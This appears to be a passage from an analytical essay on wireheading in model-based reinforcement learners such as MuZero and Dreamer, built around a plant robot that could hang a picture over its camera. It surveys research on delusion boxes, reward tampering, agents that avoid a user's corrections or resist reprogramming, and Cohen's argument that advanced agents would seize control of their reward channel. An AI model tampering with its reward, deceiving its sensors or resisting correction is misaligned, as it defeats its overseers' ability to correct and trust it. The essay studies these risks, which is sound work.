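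A bigger gap is that the argument doesn't explain how P becomes high enough. The agents don't start out knowing that their actions include a program for a box. Ring and Orseau assume that an agent has already explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument needs. But they argue later in the same paper that an agent built to preserve its own code will stop exploring in some environments, and may then never notice if those environments change. A plant robot that has never handled a picture could likewise keep giving the trick a very low probability.

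The argument also assumes nearly perfect planning, which MuZero's short, prior-guided search doesn't provide. The third assumption is that utility depends only on the agent's input, and better engineering of the planner doesn't help with that. Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument works however the agent calculates its probabilities. A more accurate model would only give the agent a better estimate of what the box can do.

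Using the box also has no downside for these agents, because they cannot die. Ring and Orseau therefore consider a second version in which the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-maximising agent with a box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can always give itself full reward, so the only remaining threat is a change to its program. A plant robot of this kind would hang up its picture and then use everything it knew about the house to stop anyone from reprogramming it. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder problem, because watching for threats exposes it to observations that it may fail to predict.

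### Scoring the world that the model infers

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds by having the agent infer a model of its environment from its history, then calculate utility from the states inside that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He judges that they are reasonably happy based on his mental model, not on anything he currently observes.

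The utility of a history h becomes

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where q is the model that best explains the agent's experience, and z is a possible sequence of states inside it. For the plant robot, z would include whether the soil was wet. When the robot considers hanging the picture, the imagined history includes the act of hanging it. A good model then predicts that later camera images will carry no information about the soil, so the estimated chance that the plants are wet doesn't rise. The robot gains nothing from the picture. The history has to include actions for this to work, because images alone would look the same either way.

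Hibbard illustrates this with two small examples, not a general proof. In the first, the environment has three on/off variables. The agent can observe two of them, can overwrite those observations, and earns utility by matching the third, which it can't observe. The variables mostly follow a repeating cycle, but each step has a 1% chance of a random disruption. An agent that doesn't overwrite its observations can match the third variable on 99% of steps, while one that does can match it on only half. In the second example, the agent has to predict a variable that it observes directly, and overwriting its observations lowers its average utility from 0.875 to 0.5. In both examples, the agent chooses not to overwrite its observations.

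These agents protect their sensors because they need the information. Hibbard acknowledges that this need disappears in a fully predictable environment once the agent has an accurate model. The agent would then have no reason to keep observing, but no particular reason to deceive itself either. A more serious limit is that the agent's actions in the first example don't affect the hidden variables, so it never has to choose between improving the world and improving its view of the world, as the plant robot routinely does.

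Before the agent has learned its model, the designers also have to say which part of that model matters. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification to match against the model after a period of training. In the first example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. A more realistic specification might be that a certain person is healthy. A specification could match nothing in the model, or several things, so Hibbard expects the method to work in the physical world, where designers can make sound assumptions about what the agent will find, but not in arbitrary environments.

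That expectation is less plausible for a learned latent state. Hibbard's example models are short programs with separate variables, while a latent state in MuZero or Dreamer is a set of unlabeled numbers. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as a main drawback of his approach, because it may be very hard to write a utility function for an agent's states if they are opaque, as in a neural network. MuZero's latent state may also omit the soil entirely when the soil doesn't affect reward. Dreamer has to reconstruct camera images, but that encourages its latent state to keep track of the soil behind the picture only if later images will reveal it.

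An accurate model also helps an agent avoid ordinary mistakes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. A robot that can't tell soil from carpet will fail long before it can deceive itself.

### Treating reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* tries to spare designers the work of writing a utility function. It assumes that the reward channel can be corrupted, so the observed reward r may be a distorted version of the true utility of the world state s. A value reinforcement learning agent uses the observed reward as evidence about which utility function is the true one, and tries to maximise that function.

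This is not enough. The agent begins with a probability C(u) for each possible utility function u. After receiving reward r in state s, it keeps only the functions that assign r to s. Their average value for s is r regardless of how they are weighted, so the agent still maximises expected observed reward.

In one example from the paper, a chess agent can either keep the game neutral or lose it. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct utility function, in which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a wrong one, in which losing is worth 1. A neutral game is worth 0 under both. The agent can also fix its reward sensor at 1. If it does this and loses on purpose, the reward of 1 rules out the correct function and leaves only the wrong one. The expected value of this plan is therefore 1, so the agent prefers it to keeping the game neutral.

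The remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. Let B(r | s) be the probability of observing reward r in state s, and C(r | s) the probability that s deserves r, according to the agent's current beliefs about utility. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might produce. Fixing the sensor at 1 makes a reward of 1 certain, although the agent is far from certain that losing deserves it, so the rule forbids the action. Among the permitted actions, value reduces to

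V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

with the sum running over states and utility functions. Observed reward has dropped out. Losing is now worth −1/3 and staying neutral is worth 0, so the agent plays on. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. The paper compares this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Self-deception would be opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

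In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. The rule can still permit distortions that favour no utility function over another, but the agent gains nothing from them.

For neural networks, this has an advantage over Hibbard's method. Designers only need to query the agent's probabilities and supply a C that agrees with B in states where the sensor is accurate. They don't have to read the latent state or identify which actions interfere with the sensor. In the simulation, two well-chosen states of this kind were enough to work out C. However, the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the paper leaves longer sequences as an open problem.

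The rule also works only if the agent's states are detailed enough to distinguish a delusion from real success. Suppose the plant robot's model gives "wet plants" and "picture of wet plants" the same latent state, as a value-equivalent model might when both lead to the same rewards. The robot expects a reward of 1 in that state and also believes the state deserves it. The two probabilities agree, so the rule allows the robot to hang the picture.

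Even an agent with a perfect representation of the world state could still choose to deceive its sensor, because the sensor's condition is part of that state. A utility function can therefore depend on whether the camera's reward program reports success. The same paper constructs such a function, which reaches its maximum when the sensor is stuck at 1. This function always fits the observed rewards, whether or not they are accurate, so no amount of reward evidence can rule it out. An agent avoids this problem only if its utility ignores the sensor's condition, or if its designers give functions of this kind a very low prior probability.

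### Scoring plans with the present reward function

The plant robot can also cheat by rewriting the engineer's reward program so that it always outputs 1. A planner predicts this change before making it, and a proposal called model lookahead makes use of that prediction. Designers can base reward on the predicted future and give a low score to any plan that involves replacing the reward function. The score has to be given before the plan is carried out, because the old function can't penalize the change once it has been replaced.

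Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give a formal version that they call simulation optimization. An ordinary agent maximises the discounted sum of the rewards it expects to receive:

Σ γᵏ rₖ

Their alternative takes the reward function that the agent has now, Rₜ, and applies it to each imagined history of actions and observations:

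Σ γᵏ Rₜ(a₁o₁ … aₖoₖ)

If the robot imagines rewriting its reward program, the first formula adds up a long run of 1s. Under the second, the current program evaluates the imagined camera images, detects dry plants and gives the plan a low score. The robot then has no reason to rewrite the program, but it still has a reason to hang the picture, because the current program would give imagined images of wet plants a high score. Everitt and Hutter say that their method leaves this incentive in place. Observations come before rewards in the causal chain, and they are the reward function's only input.

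Everitt and Hutter suggest that a person could reduce the remaining incentive by continuing to correct a learned reward function. If the robot hung up the picture, its owner could report that the plants were dying, and the updated function would stop rewarding that image. The robot would then have to do something useful or find a new trick. This defence works only while the robot can't also corrupt the owner's feedback, and they describe it as imperfect. Their later work on reward tampering superseded the report in which they proposed it.

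Everitt and Hutter think the method probably requires a model-based agent, because the agent has to predict a future separately from evaluating it. A model-free agent learns a value that combines prediction and evaluation, and Everitt and Hutter could see no way to separate them. Planning can therefore make one kind of tampering easier to prevent.

Having a model isn't enough, though. The engineer's program reads camera images, and MuZero's model doesn't predict any, so the program would have nothing to read. Running the program on images from Dreamer's decoder would take some extra computation and bring Dreamer closer to Everitt and Hutter's formula, but the picture would still fool it.

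Planning alone does not create a preference for delusion. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising and knowledge-seeking agents plan in the same way and have the same delusion box available, but only the reward-maximising agent has a lasting reason to use it. The preference depends on whether the planner's utility is defined over its input or over the part of the world that the input is supposed to measure. Neither MuZero nor Dreamer makes that choice explicit, because both score imagined futures with functions learned from the reward signal.

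## Does a learned reward predictor stand for the signal or for the state behind it?

The plant robot's ordinary experience can't show whether its reward predictor responds to the plants or to the image, because the two always agreed. Let w be 1 when the plants are wet and 0 when they are dry, and let m be 1 when the camera image shows wet plants and 0 when it doesn't. The reward predictor could have learned either of two rules:

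r̂ = w  or  r̂ = m

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and their predictions differ only in a case like the picture over the lens, where w is 0 and m is 1.

However, the predictor is always trained on the reward that arrived, which favours the image as the explanation. Suppose the picture hides dry plants in a fraction ε of the training steps, and the robot receives a reward of 1 each time. The rule r̂ = m still makes no errors, while r̂ = w has an average squared error of ε. When a program computes rewards from the camera image, those rewards can be evidence against the world state as the explanation, but never against the image.

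Reinforcement learning research normally assumes that the difference between the reward signal and the state behind it doesn't matter. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the reward signal as "one special observation of the world", and says a critical assumption of the field is that this observation corresponds to how desirable the current state of affairs is. Once the picture is up, the observation no longer matches the state, and the predictor's target follows the observation.

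A designer might instead define reward as a function of the hidden world state, whether or not the agent can perceive it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that such a reward is in general unlearnable, even under assumptions that rule out traps (mistakes the agent can't undo). The predictor has to get information about the soil through some channel, and the robot may be able to interfere with that channel too.

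### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) bases an argument about very capable agents on this ambiguity. Cohen and Hutter give a short version in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

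In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen describes two models the agent might form. Under the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera sees, which is closer to the agent's own computation. (There are others, such as the number that travels down a wire after software has read the image.) As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models give the past rewards the same probability, so the evidence leaves their relative odds unchanged:

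P(distal | past) / P(proximal | past) = P(distal) / P(proximal)

The agent can test which model is correct by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will be the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, and from then on it will try to maximise the number the camera records. Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent would use all the energy it could get to protect its camera, leaving none for people.

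The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes into account the value of what it might learn.
3. It doesn't begin with a very strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. With enough kinds of action available, an agent could probably take over the world.
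6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including people trying to stop it.

Some numbers for the plant robot show how much the argument depends on the second and fourth assumptions. Suppose the robot earns an average of 0.5 per step by doing its job, and testing the picture takes ten steps that earn nothing. If the proximal model is right, the robot can then earn 1 per step indefinitely. If it's wrong, the robot goes back to its job. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the test is worthwhile once the robot assigns the proximal model a probability of about 3%. A robot that maximized only its next five rewards would never run the test. Cohen accepts that, for this reason, the argument doesn't apply to short-sighted agents.

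MuZero and Dreamer don't plan this way by default. Each has one reward predictor rather than a set of competing hypotheses, and neither explicitly credits a plan for the information it would reveal. If the predictor gave the picture an expected reward of 0.03, matching the 3% probability, hanging it would score much worse than honest work. In this example, hanging the picture scores better only once the predicted reward reaches about 0.52. An agent could still learn to run such tests if its training included many situations where they increased reward, but the design itself doesn't include the second assumption.

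The third assumption fails in some settings too. In Cohen's example of a chess program, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game and evaluates the result. A rational agent would have little reason to test the more complicated hypothesis, and would struggle to test it by moving pawns. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its ordinary work can add the proximal hypothesis with little added complexity.

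The podcast's hosts suggest showing the agent the trick during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal model can adapt. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the agent may learn "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". That rule is more complicated, but the distal model stays as simple as before. Cohen allows that enough such exceptions might produce a strong bias towards the distal model, and he would like people to investigate this.

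The hosts also asked why an agent capable of defending its camera from comets wouldn't change its own code instead. An agent might decide that reward is the value in some memory cell and set that value to the maximum. Cohen answered that such an agent would still expect people to notice and shut it down, so it would have the same reason to seize control.

A more fundamental objection is that trained agents may not aim at reward at all, as Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent must work out its goal in each game, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about that goal, and it may be able to tamper with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. For a chess program,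 he thinks the dispute is mostly verbal, since "it believes reward comes from winning" and "it just wants to win" describe the same behaviour.

That reply works best for agents that keep meeting new tasks. A robot that has always tended the same plants could finish training with r̂ = w and never need to work out where its reward comes from. But Turner's objection is also limited, because he says in a note added in 2023 that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. This leaves open whether it applies to a planner that explicitly ranks futures by predicted reward. Cohen later put probabilities on his assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. A commenter on that essay thought it plausible that such an agent would form hypotheses as well as a person does, and was fairly confident that Turner's disagreement was about something else.

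### Forecasting a reward or judging a state

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) develops Everitt and Hutter's simulation optimization under the name current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). A standard planner forecasts the rewards it will receive, while a current-RF planner forecasts states and scores them with its current reward function, Rₜ. The paper illustrates the difference with a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. On two other squares, the agent can switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

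The standard planner sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both. A current-RF planner that ignores possible changes to its reward function has no reason to touch the switches or avoid the user, so it accepts the user's correction and gathers diamonds. A current-RF planner that anticipates changes will avoid the user, because the correction would make it stop collecting rocks.

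The reward predictors in MuZero and Dreamer fit both descriptions. During planning or imagination, each applies its current weights to imagined latent states, just as a current-RF planner applies Rₜ. But the weights were trained on received rewards, so the output is also a forecast of the reward the agent will receive. Everitt and colleagues note that an implemented reward function is a program that can take any input. MuZero can't run that program on an imagined state, so it uses a learned substitute, which may be wrong about states unlike those in its training data.

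Suppose the training data contain no tampering, and the plant robot simulates rewriting its reward program so that it always outputs 1. The plants stay dry in the simulation. Dry plants never came with a reward in the training data, so the predictor will probably give the plan a low score, even though the robot would receive the maximum reward. In this case the predictor acts like a current-RF planner's reward function. But images of wet plants always came with rewards, so if the robot simulates hanging the picture and this produces a similar latent state, the predictor will give that plan a high score. Training without tampering should therefore make the robot less likely to rewrite its program, but it offers much less protection against the picture.

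If the training data do contain successful tampering, the predictor learns to predict the rewards that followed, and both tricks can score highly. It then forecasts the signal, as a standard planner does. This can happen to MuZero and DreamerV3 during training if they ever try a trick that works, but to Dreamer 4 only if its recordings already contain one.

MuZero's value function is, from the start, closer to a forecast of the signal. It estimates total future reward and is trained partly on rewards the agent actually received, whereas a current-RF planner scores each imagined state separately. If past tampering led to a long run of rewards, the value at the end of an imagined path may include them even when the path stops before any tampering.

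To deal with tampered camera images, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea of utility over model states into a belief-based reward,

rₜ = R(Bₜ)

where the belief state Bₜ summarises the agent's history. They give the internal state of a recurrent network as an example and cite the MuZero paper. MuZero's reward predictor therefore already has roughly the right form, since it calculates reward from something like a belief. But the method works only if R can tell from the belief state whether the task is complete. MuZero's training never compares the predictor with the task, only with the signal.

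The reward function also has to stay matched to the way the model encodes its beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour with the other. MuZero and DreamerV3 avoid this mismatch by training the model and the reward predictor together, so designers can't easily freeze a predictor from before any tampering and let the rest of the model keep learning.

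### Desires defined on a world model

Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, starts from the same limitation, that a planner can't query the true reward function about hypothetical situations, so it has to learn which situations are rewarding by experiencing them. The planner learns to rate concepts in its world model, and Byrnes calls these ratings "desires". A planner can therefore try to achieve something without trying to maximise its reward signal.

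He imagines the system as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. Whenever a reward differs from what the agent's desires predicted, the demon looks at what the agent is thinking about and makes it more or less desirable. The demon doesn't understand the world or know what determines the reward, so it uses simple rules of thumb. In MuZero, the demon corresponds to the training updates, and the desires to the reward predictor and value function. (Byrnes explains that having both is useful. When value suddenly drops along an imagined path, a planner with only a value function can't tell whether it has just collected a reward or its estimates are inconsistent.)

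On this account, someone can know that a drug would produce an intense reward and still not want it. MuZero has less room to predict a reward without favouring plans that lead to it, because its reward predictor and value function, which score its plans, are also its only forecasts of the signal. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the picture will bring reward, that forecast raises the score of plans that lead to the picture. A planner could predict the reward without favouring such plans if its world model represented the physical reward channel separately from the predictor that scores its plans. This is closer to the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind.

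He gives three considerations that affect whether an agent comes to desire the signal itself. One is timing. If credit goes mainly to whatever comes slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives too late to receive much of it, so the plant robot is less likely to desire the number. Timing doesn't make the robot less likely to desire the camera image, because the image shows wet plants before the reward program has computed anything.

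Byrnes calls another consideration "finders keepers". Once some concept predicts a reward well, there is no more surprise, and the demon stops editing. A child who learns that candy is rewarding may later learn that certain neural signals predict the same reward, but this doesn't automatically make the child want the neural signals. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. A simple version of the plant robot's predictor shows why the order matters:

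r̂ = αw + βm

Training changes α and β in proportion to the prediction error whenever their features are present. If the robot learns about the plants first, α reaches 1, the error disappears and β stays at 0, so the predicted reward for the picture is 0. If it learns from the image first, the prediction for the picture is 1. If both features are available from the start and learn at the same rate, each coefficient ends at 0.5, and so does the prediction for the picture. Neural networks behave less neatly, but they can also split credit between features that always occur together. Even if the robot learned about the plants first, β will rise if it tries the picture and receives a full reward, because the prediction error returns.

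The learning system's priors also matter. Byrnes suggests they may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts when both predict the reward. He bases this on a comparison between brain regions and says he is still confused about the details. This seems plausible for a robot that learns from pixels. It can tell from a single frame that the image shows wet plants, but it needs memory and some understanding of how cameras work to tell that the plants behind the picture are dry. The robot may therefore also learn the image concept first, in which case finders keepers would favour that concept.

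This is compatible with Cohen's chess example, although it comes close to contradicting it. For a chess program, winning is simpler to represent than the physical reward channel. For the plant robot, an image of wet plants is simpler to represent than the state of the soil, and the reward program may be more complicated than either. A bias towards simplicity could therefore produce an agent that pursues the image but not the reward number.

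Byrnes also distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, where it wants nothing else. He expects the weak kind, because the demon gives credit to many things besides the signal, just as people want to feel good but also care about friends and food. The same distinction applies to a desire for an image. With the equal split above, the robot's predictor gives 0.5 to the picture and 1 to plants that are visibly wet. Watering therefore averages higher than the picture if it keeps the plants wet 80% of the time, but lower if it keeps them wet only 40% of the time. So an agent with a weak drive can still fail the forced-choice test when the real task is hard enough.

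Cohen's agent has the strong drive by construction, because it plans only for future reward. One reply to Byrnes's essay agrees that such analyses probably don't apply directly to reinforcement learning agents, but says they can apply to planning agents designed to maximise future reward. MuZero falls somewhere between the two, because it maximises its own forecast of reward. The more accurate that forecast is in situations MuZero has never experienced, the more it would behave like Cohen's agent. If the forecast generalises less accurately, MuZero might pursue wet plants rather than the reward signal.

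Another reply is that much the same considerations apply to model-free agents, because their value functions are learned from the same rewards, with the same ambiguity between w and m.

### When success and delusion share a latent state

The discussion so far assumes that the predictor could depend on either of two features, the signal or the state behind it. A model trained only on rewards might not represent the two separately. The following argument is an inference from the definition of value equivalence, not an experimental result.

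Call a delusion d perfect if it matches real success s in every reward the agent could go on to receive. For any sequence of k actions,

E[ rₖ | s, a₁ … aₖ ] = E[ rₖ | d, a₁ … aₖ ]

A value-equivalent model has to get only rewards and values right, so it can represent s and d with the same latent state z without making any errors. If it does, any function of z gives both the same score, including the reward predictor and any better utility function a designer might write for z. Byrnes's suggestion of finding the reward signal in an agent's world model and fixing its desirability at neutral wouldn't work here, because the model has no separate representation of a false signal.

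The planner would then choose between s and d by how easy they are to reach. With a discount factor of 0.997, a permanent reward of 1 has a value of about 328 if it starts after five steps and about 323 if it starts after ten. The robot would therefore hang the picture if that took five steps and watering the plants took ten, and would water the plants if the distances were reversed.

Few real delusions are perfect in this sense. If the robot does nothing for a week, real plants dry out and the rewards stop, while the picture keeps producing them. A model that predicts rewards correctly has to represent that difference, which favours the picture. If the picture tends to fall down, the model has to represent that too, which favours the plants. In both cases the model distinguishes real success from the delusion only to the extent that their rewards differ.

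A value-equivalent model also doesn't have to represent wet plants and a picture of them as the same state. MuZero's network receives recent images and actions, so its latent state may retain information about the robot lifting the picture even though the loss doesn't require it. If the training data contain no delusions, the definition of value equivalence doesn't determine how the model will represent one. A nearly perfect picture may still produce the same latent state as wet plants because the images are nearly the same.

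### Whether reconstructing images helps

Dreamer is trained to reconstruct its observations, which encourages its latent state to keep details that never affect reward. If the picture has a visible edge, or its leaves never move, the latent state should record this. A perfect print shows no such flaws in the current image, so training encourages Dreamer to keep track of the soil only if later images will reveal it.

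Everitt and colleagues make the same point about any model trained to predict observations, but they also give an example where later observations do reveal the actual state. In another version of their grid world, the agent can see only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to its camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area, so a standard agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and going there. But if it tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear and it sees clearly again. To predict that view accurately, a model has to keep track of the real diamonds. They conclude that, for an agent with such a model, some belief-based reward functions encourage the intended task.

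The plant robot could be in a similar position if the picture sometimes fell down during training. Dreamer would then have to remember whether the plants behind the picture were wet in order to predict the next image. It would not need to learn this if the picture always stayed up until the end of the episode, or if nobody ever hung a picture in the recordings.

But even if the latent state represents the soil, the reward predictor may not use that information. If the training data include the picture and the rewards it brought, the predictor has to predict high rewards for those steps to fit the data, however clearly the latent state represents the dry soil. If the picture never appears in the data, the extra detail lets the predictor distinguish it from real success, but the training data don't determine which should score higher. Designers could use that detail by training a separate reward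 function on examples where they had checked the soil themselves. DreamerV3's reward predictor trains on rewards from the environment, so with enough experience of the picture it would learn that the soil's condition makes no difference to the reward while the picture is up.

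## How would a planner and a model-free policy each come to prefer a delusion?

A planner can hang the picture for the first time because its model predicts a good result, whereas a model-free policy has to hang it before it can learn that doing so brings reward. This difference affects how soon each robot finds the trick, and the size of the effect depends on details best shown in a worked example.

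The numbers here are an illustration and describe no real system. Suppose the plants keep drying out, so a robot that waters them earns an average reward of 0.6 per step. Hanging the picture takes three steps that earn nothing, and every step after that earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two options are worth

watering: 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6

picture: 0.9³ × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.29

The picture yields more reward, although it does nothing for the plants. Any agent that estimates both values correctly and maximises reward will choose it, with or without a model.

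A planner that has never hung the picture has to rely on its reward predictor. If the predictor gives the imagined state with the picture up a reward of p per step, the plan is worth 7.29p, and the planner chooses it only if

7.29p > 6, or p > 0.82 approximately

A predictor that responds only to the image outputs 1, so its robot hangs the picture. A predictor that splits credit equally between the plants and the image outputs 0.5, so its robot keeps watering.

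The threshold depends on the number of unrewarded steps and the discount factor. A fourth unrewarded step would raise it to 0.91, and a fifth would raise it above 1, the highest reward the robot can get. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the threshold drops to about 0.61, because three unrewarded steps lose little compared with the long run of rewards that follows.

### How far ahead the search has to look

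These values add up rewards forever, which no search can do step by step. Suppose the planner looks H steps ahead and counts nothing after that. If the predictor gives the picture a reward of 1, the two plans score

watering: 6 × (1 − 0.9ᴴ)

picture: 7.29 − 10 × 0.9ᴴ

Watering still scores higher at 10 steps, 3.91 to 3.80, but the picture scores higher at 11, 4.15 to 4.12. A planner with no value estimate therefore has to look at least 11 steps ahead to prefer the picture. If its predictor is less confident, it has to look further ahead, 16 steps when p is 0.9 and 25 when p is 0.85. With five actions to choose from, there are almost 49 million sequences of 11 actions, so a real planner would have to search selectively.

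MuZero can use shorter searches because it adds a learned value at the end of each imagined path. A three-step search is just long enough to put the picture up, and it scores that path at 0.729v, where v is the learned value of the state reached. This is higher than the score for watering if v is above 8.23. The correct value of v is 10, so three steps are enough if the value function already reflects long-run rewards.

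But the value function may not encode it. In the robot's ordinary experience, a view of wet plants was followed by more drying and watering, and was worth about 6. If the value function gives the picture that same value, the three-step plan scores only 4.37 and loses, so a shallow planner does not choose the picture even when the reward predictor outputs 1. A value function that gives 6 to every state adds the same amount to both plans, so the search again needs 11 steps.

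Dreamer needs less depth because it discounts future rewards less. At a discount factor of 0.997, the picture's return exceeds watering's after eight steps. With λ set to 1, Dreamer's 16 imagined steps would therefore favour the picture on predicted rewards alone, even if its critic rated the picture no higher than ordinary watering.

### Finding the picture by prediction or by accident

A planner can imagine all 125 possible sequences of three moves without trying any of them. To find the trick by planning, it needs a model that correctly predicts what the camera will show, or at least what reward will follow, when the robot lifts a print to the lens. MuZero's model may not predict this correctly, because He and colleagues found it less accurate for policies unlike those that had gathered its data, and a robot that has spent its time watering has gathered little data about prints.

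Dreamer's actor still has to try the three moves, but it can do so in imagination. If it gives each move a 2% chance, about eight in every million imagined sequences will begin by hanging the picture. The other sequences use computing time but no steps in the real environment.

A model-free robot makes these attempts in the house. Suppose it usually takes the action it rates highest, but 10% of the time picks one of its five actions at random. Each of the three moves then has a probability of 0.1/5, or 0.02, and the chance of making all three in a row is

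0.02³ = 0.000008

or 8 in a million per attempt. If a new attempt can begin at any step, the first success takes about 128,000 steps on average. For comparison, the Atari 100K benchmark, which tests how well agents learn from little experience, allows 100,000 steps in each game. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) equates this with roughly two hours of human play.

That calculation assumes that the robot never rates one of the three moves highest, that only one sequence of moves works, and that any other action in between undoes the progress. The last assumption matters most. If the robot could keep the picture in its hand while it went on watering, it would need only one 1-in-50 accident for each move, and would hang the picture after about 150 steps on average. Many physical tricks probably fall between these extremes, because objects tend to stay where a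 robot leaves them. A robot whose designers reduce its random actions to zero during training may never hang the picture.

Better exploration also changes the odds. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) repeats each randomly chosen action for a random number of steps. If hanging the picture meant moving left three times, and a quarter of the repeats lasted that long, a single random choice would succeed with probability 0.02 × 0.25, or 1 in 200. Repetition would help much less if the robot had to make three different moves.

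A more ambitious agent pursues what it might learn several steps later. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives the example of a treasure chest at the end of a chain of N steps, where the expected learning time of an agent that relies on random perturbations grows like 2ᴺ. An optimistic agent instead gives each action the highest value that its evidence still allows, so it keeps heading towards places it hasn't checked. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) combined randomised value estimates with deep neural networks in an agent that has no model of the environment, and reported faster learning on most Atari games. A robot that explored this way could find the picture long before 128,000 steps, so the poor odds above are due as much to crude exploration as to the lack of a model.

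A planner can also fail to find a trick that a random explorer would find. If its predictor gives the picture 0.5, the planner doesn't hang it, never receives the reward of 1 and has no reason to change the prediction. This underestimate can last indefinitely unless the agent explores for some other reason, whereas an overestimate would lead the planner to hang the picture and test the prediction. Planners therefore have an advantage in discovering the trick only if their predictors already rate the picture highly.

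### What the first try teaches

Once the robot has hung the picture, it receives a real reward, r. A simple reward model, such as the one that Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, use in their smallest experiments, moves its prediction a fixed fraction α of the way towards that reward:

r̂ ← r̂ + α(r − r̂)

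Suppose the engineer has in fact put a probe in the soil, and the reward program ignores the camera. Then the predicted reward of 1 was a hallucination. With α at 0.5, one unrewarded trial lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.82, so the planner goes back to watering. With α at 0.1, this takes two trials.

If the reward program does read the camera, the picture earns 1. A planner that predicted 1 has no error to correct, so its prediction stays the same. A planner that had predicted only 0.9 would raise its prediction to 0.95. Real experience therefore corrects a hallucinated reward but confirms a real delusion, because the planner learns by comparing its prediction with the reward signal, not with the soil.

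Everitt and colleagues trace this to a feature of ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts a corrupt state that reports a high reward. They also prove that greater care in interpreting the rewards may not help. They consider an agent that treats observed rewards as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward, in a world where only a few states are corrupt and the agent can't get trapped. In the worst case, its average loss per step still approaches

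1 − 1/n

where n is the number of states that might be corrupt and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ten such states, the agent loses 0.9 per step. It settles on whichever state appears best from the rewards, and that state may be corrupt.

Their remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from somewhere else, such as a person's evaluation or stories about what people value. If at most q states give corrupt information, the agent can recover the true reward of any state that it can observe from more than 2q states, because a majority of the reports must be correct. It can also rely on a single report from a state known to be safe. For the plant robot, a report received in another room that the plants behind the picture are dry could contradict the predictor, which more time in front of the picture could not do.

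A model-free robot gets the same misleading confirmation but may take longer to act on it. If it uses a simple method that updates only the value of the action it has just taken, it learns on the first visit that having the picture up is worth a lot. On later visits it can pass some of that value back, one action per visit, to hanging the picture, then carrying it, then picking it up. It therefore needs at least four visits before it rates picking up the picture above watering. Methods that pass credit back over several steps at once need fewer. A planner with an accurate model can connect picking up the picture with having it up by simulating the three moves.

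Given enough exploration, both robots should learn to prefer the delusion. Everitt and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard model-free method, converges in simple settings to the policy that maximises observed reward, provided it stores a separate value for each state and action. In this example, that policy hangs the picture. Planning therefore mainly affects how soon the robot prefers the delusion and whether it needs an accident first.

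### Replay and the speed of learning

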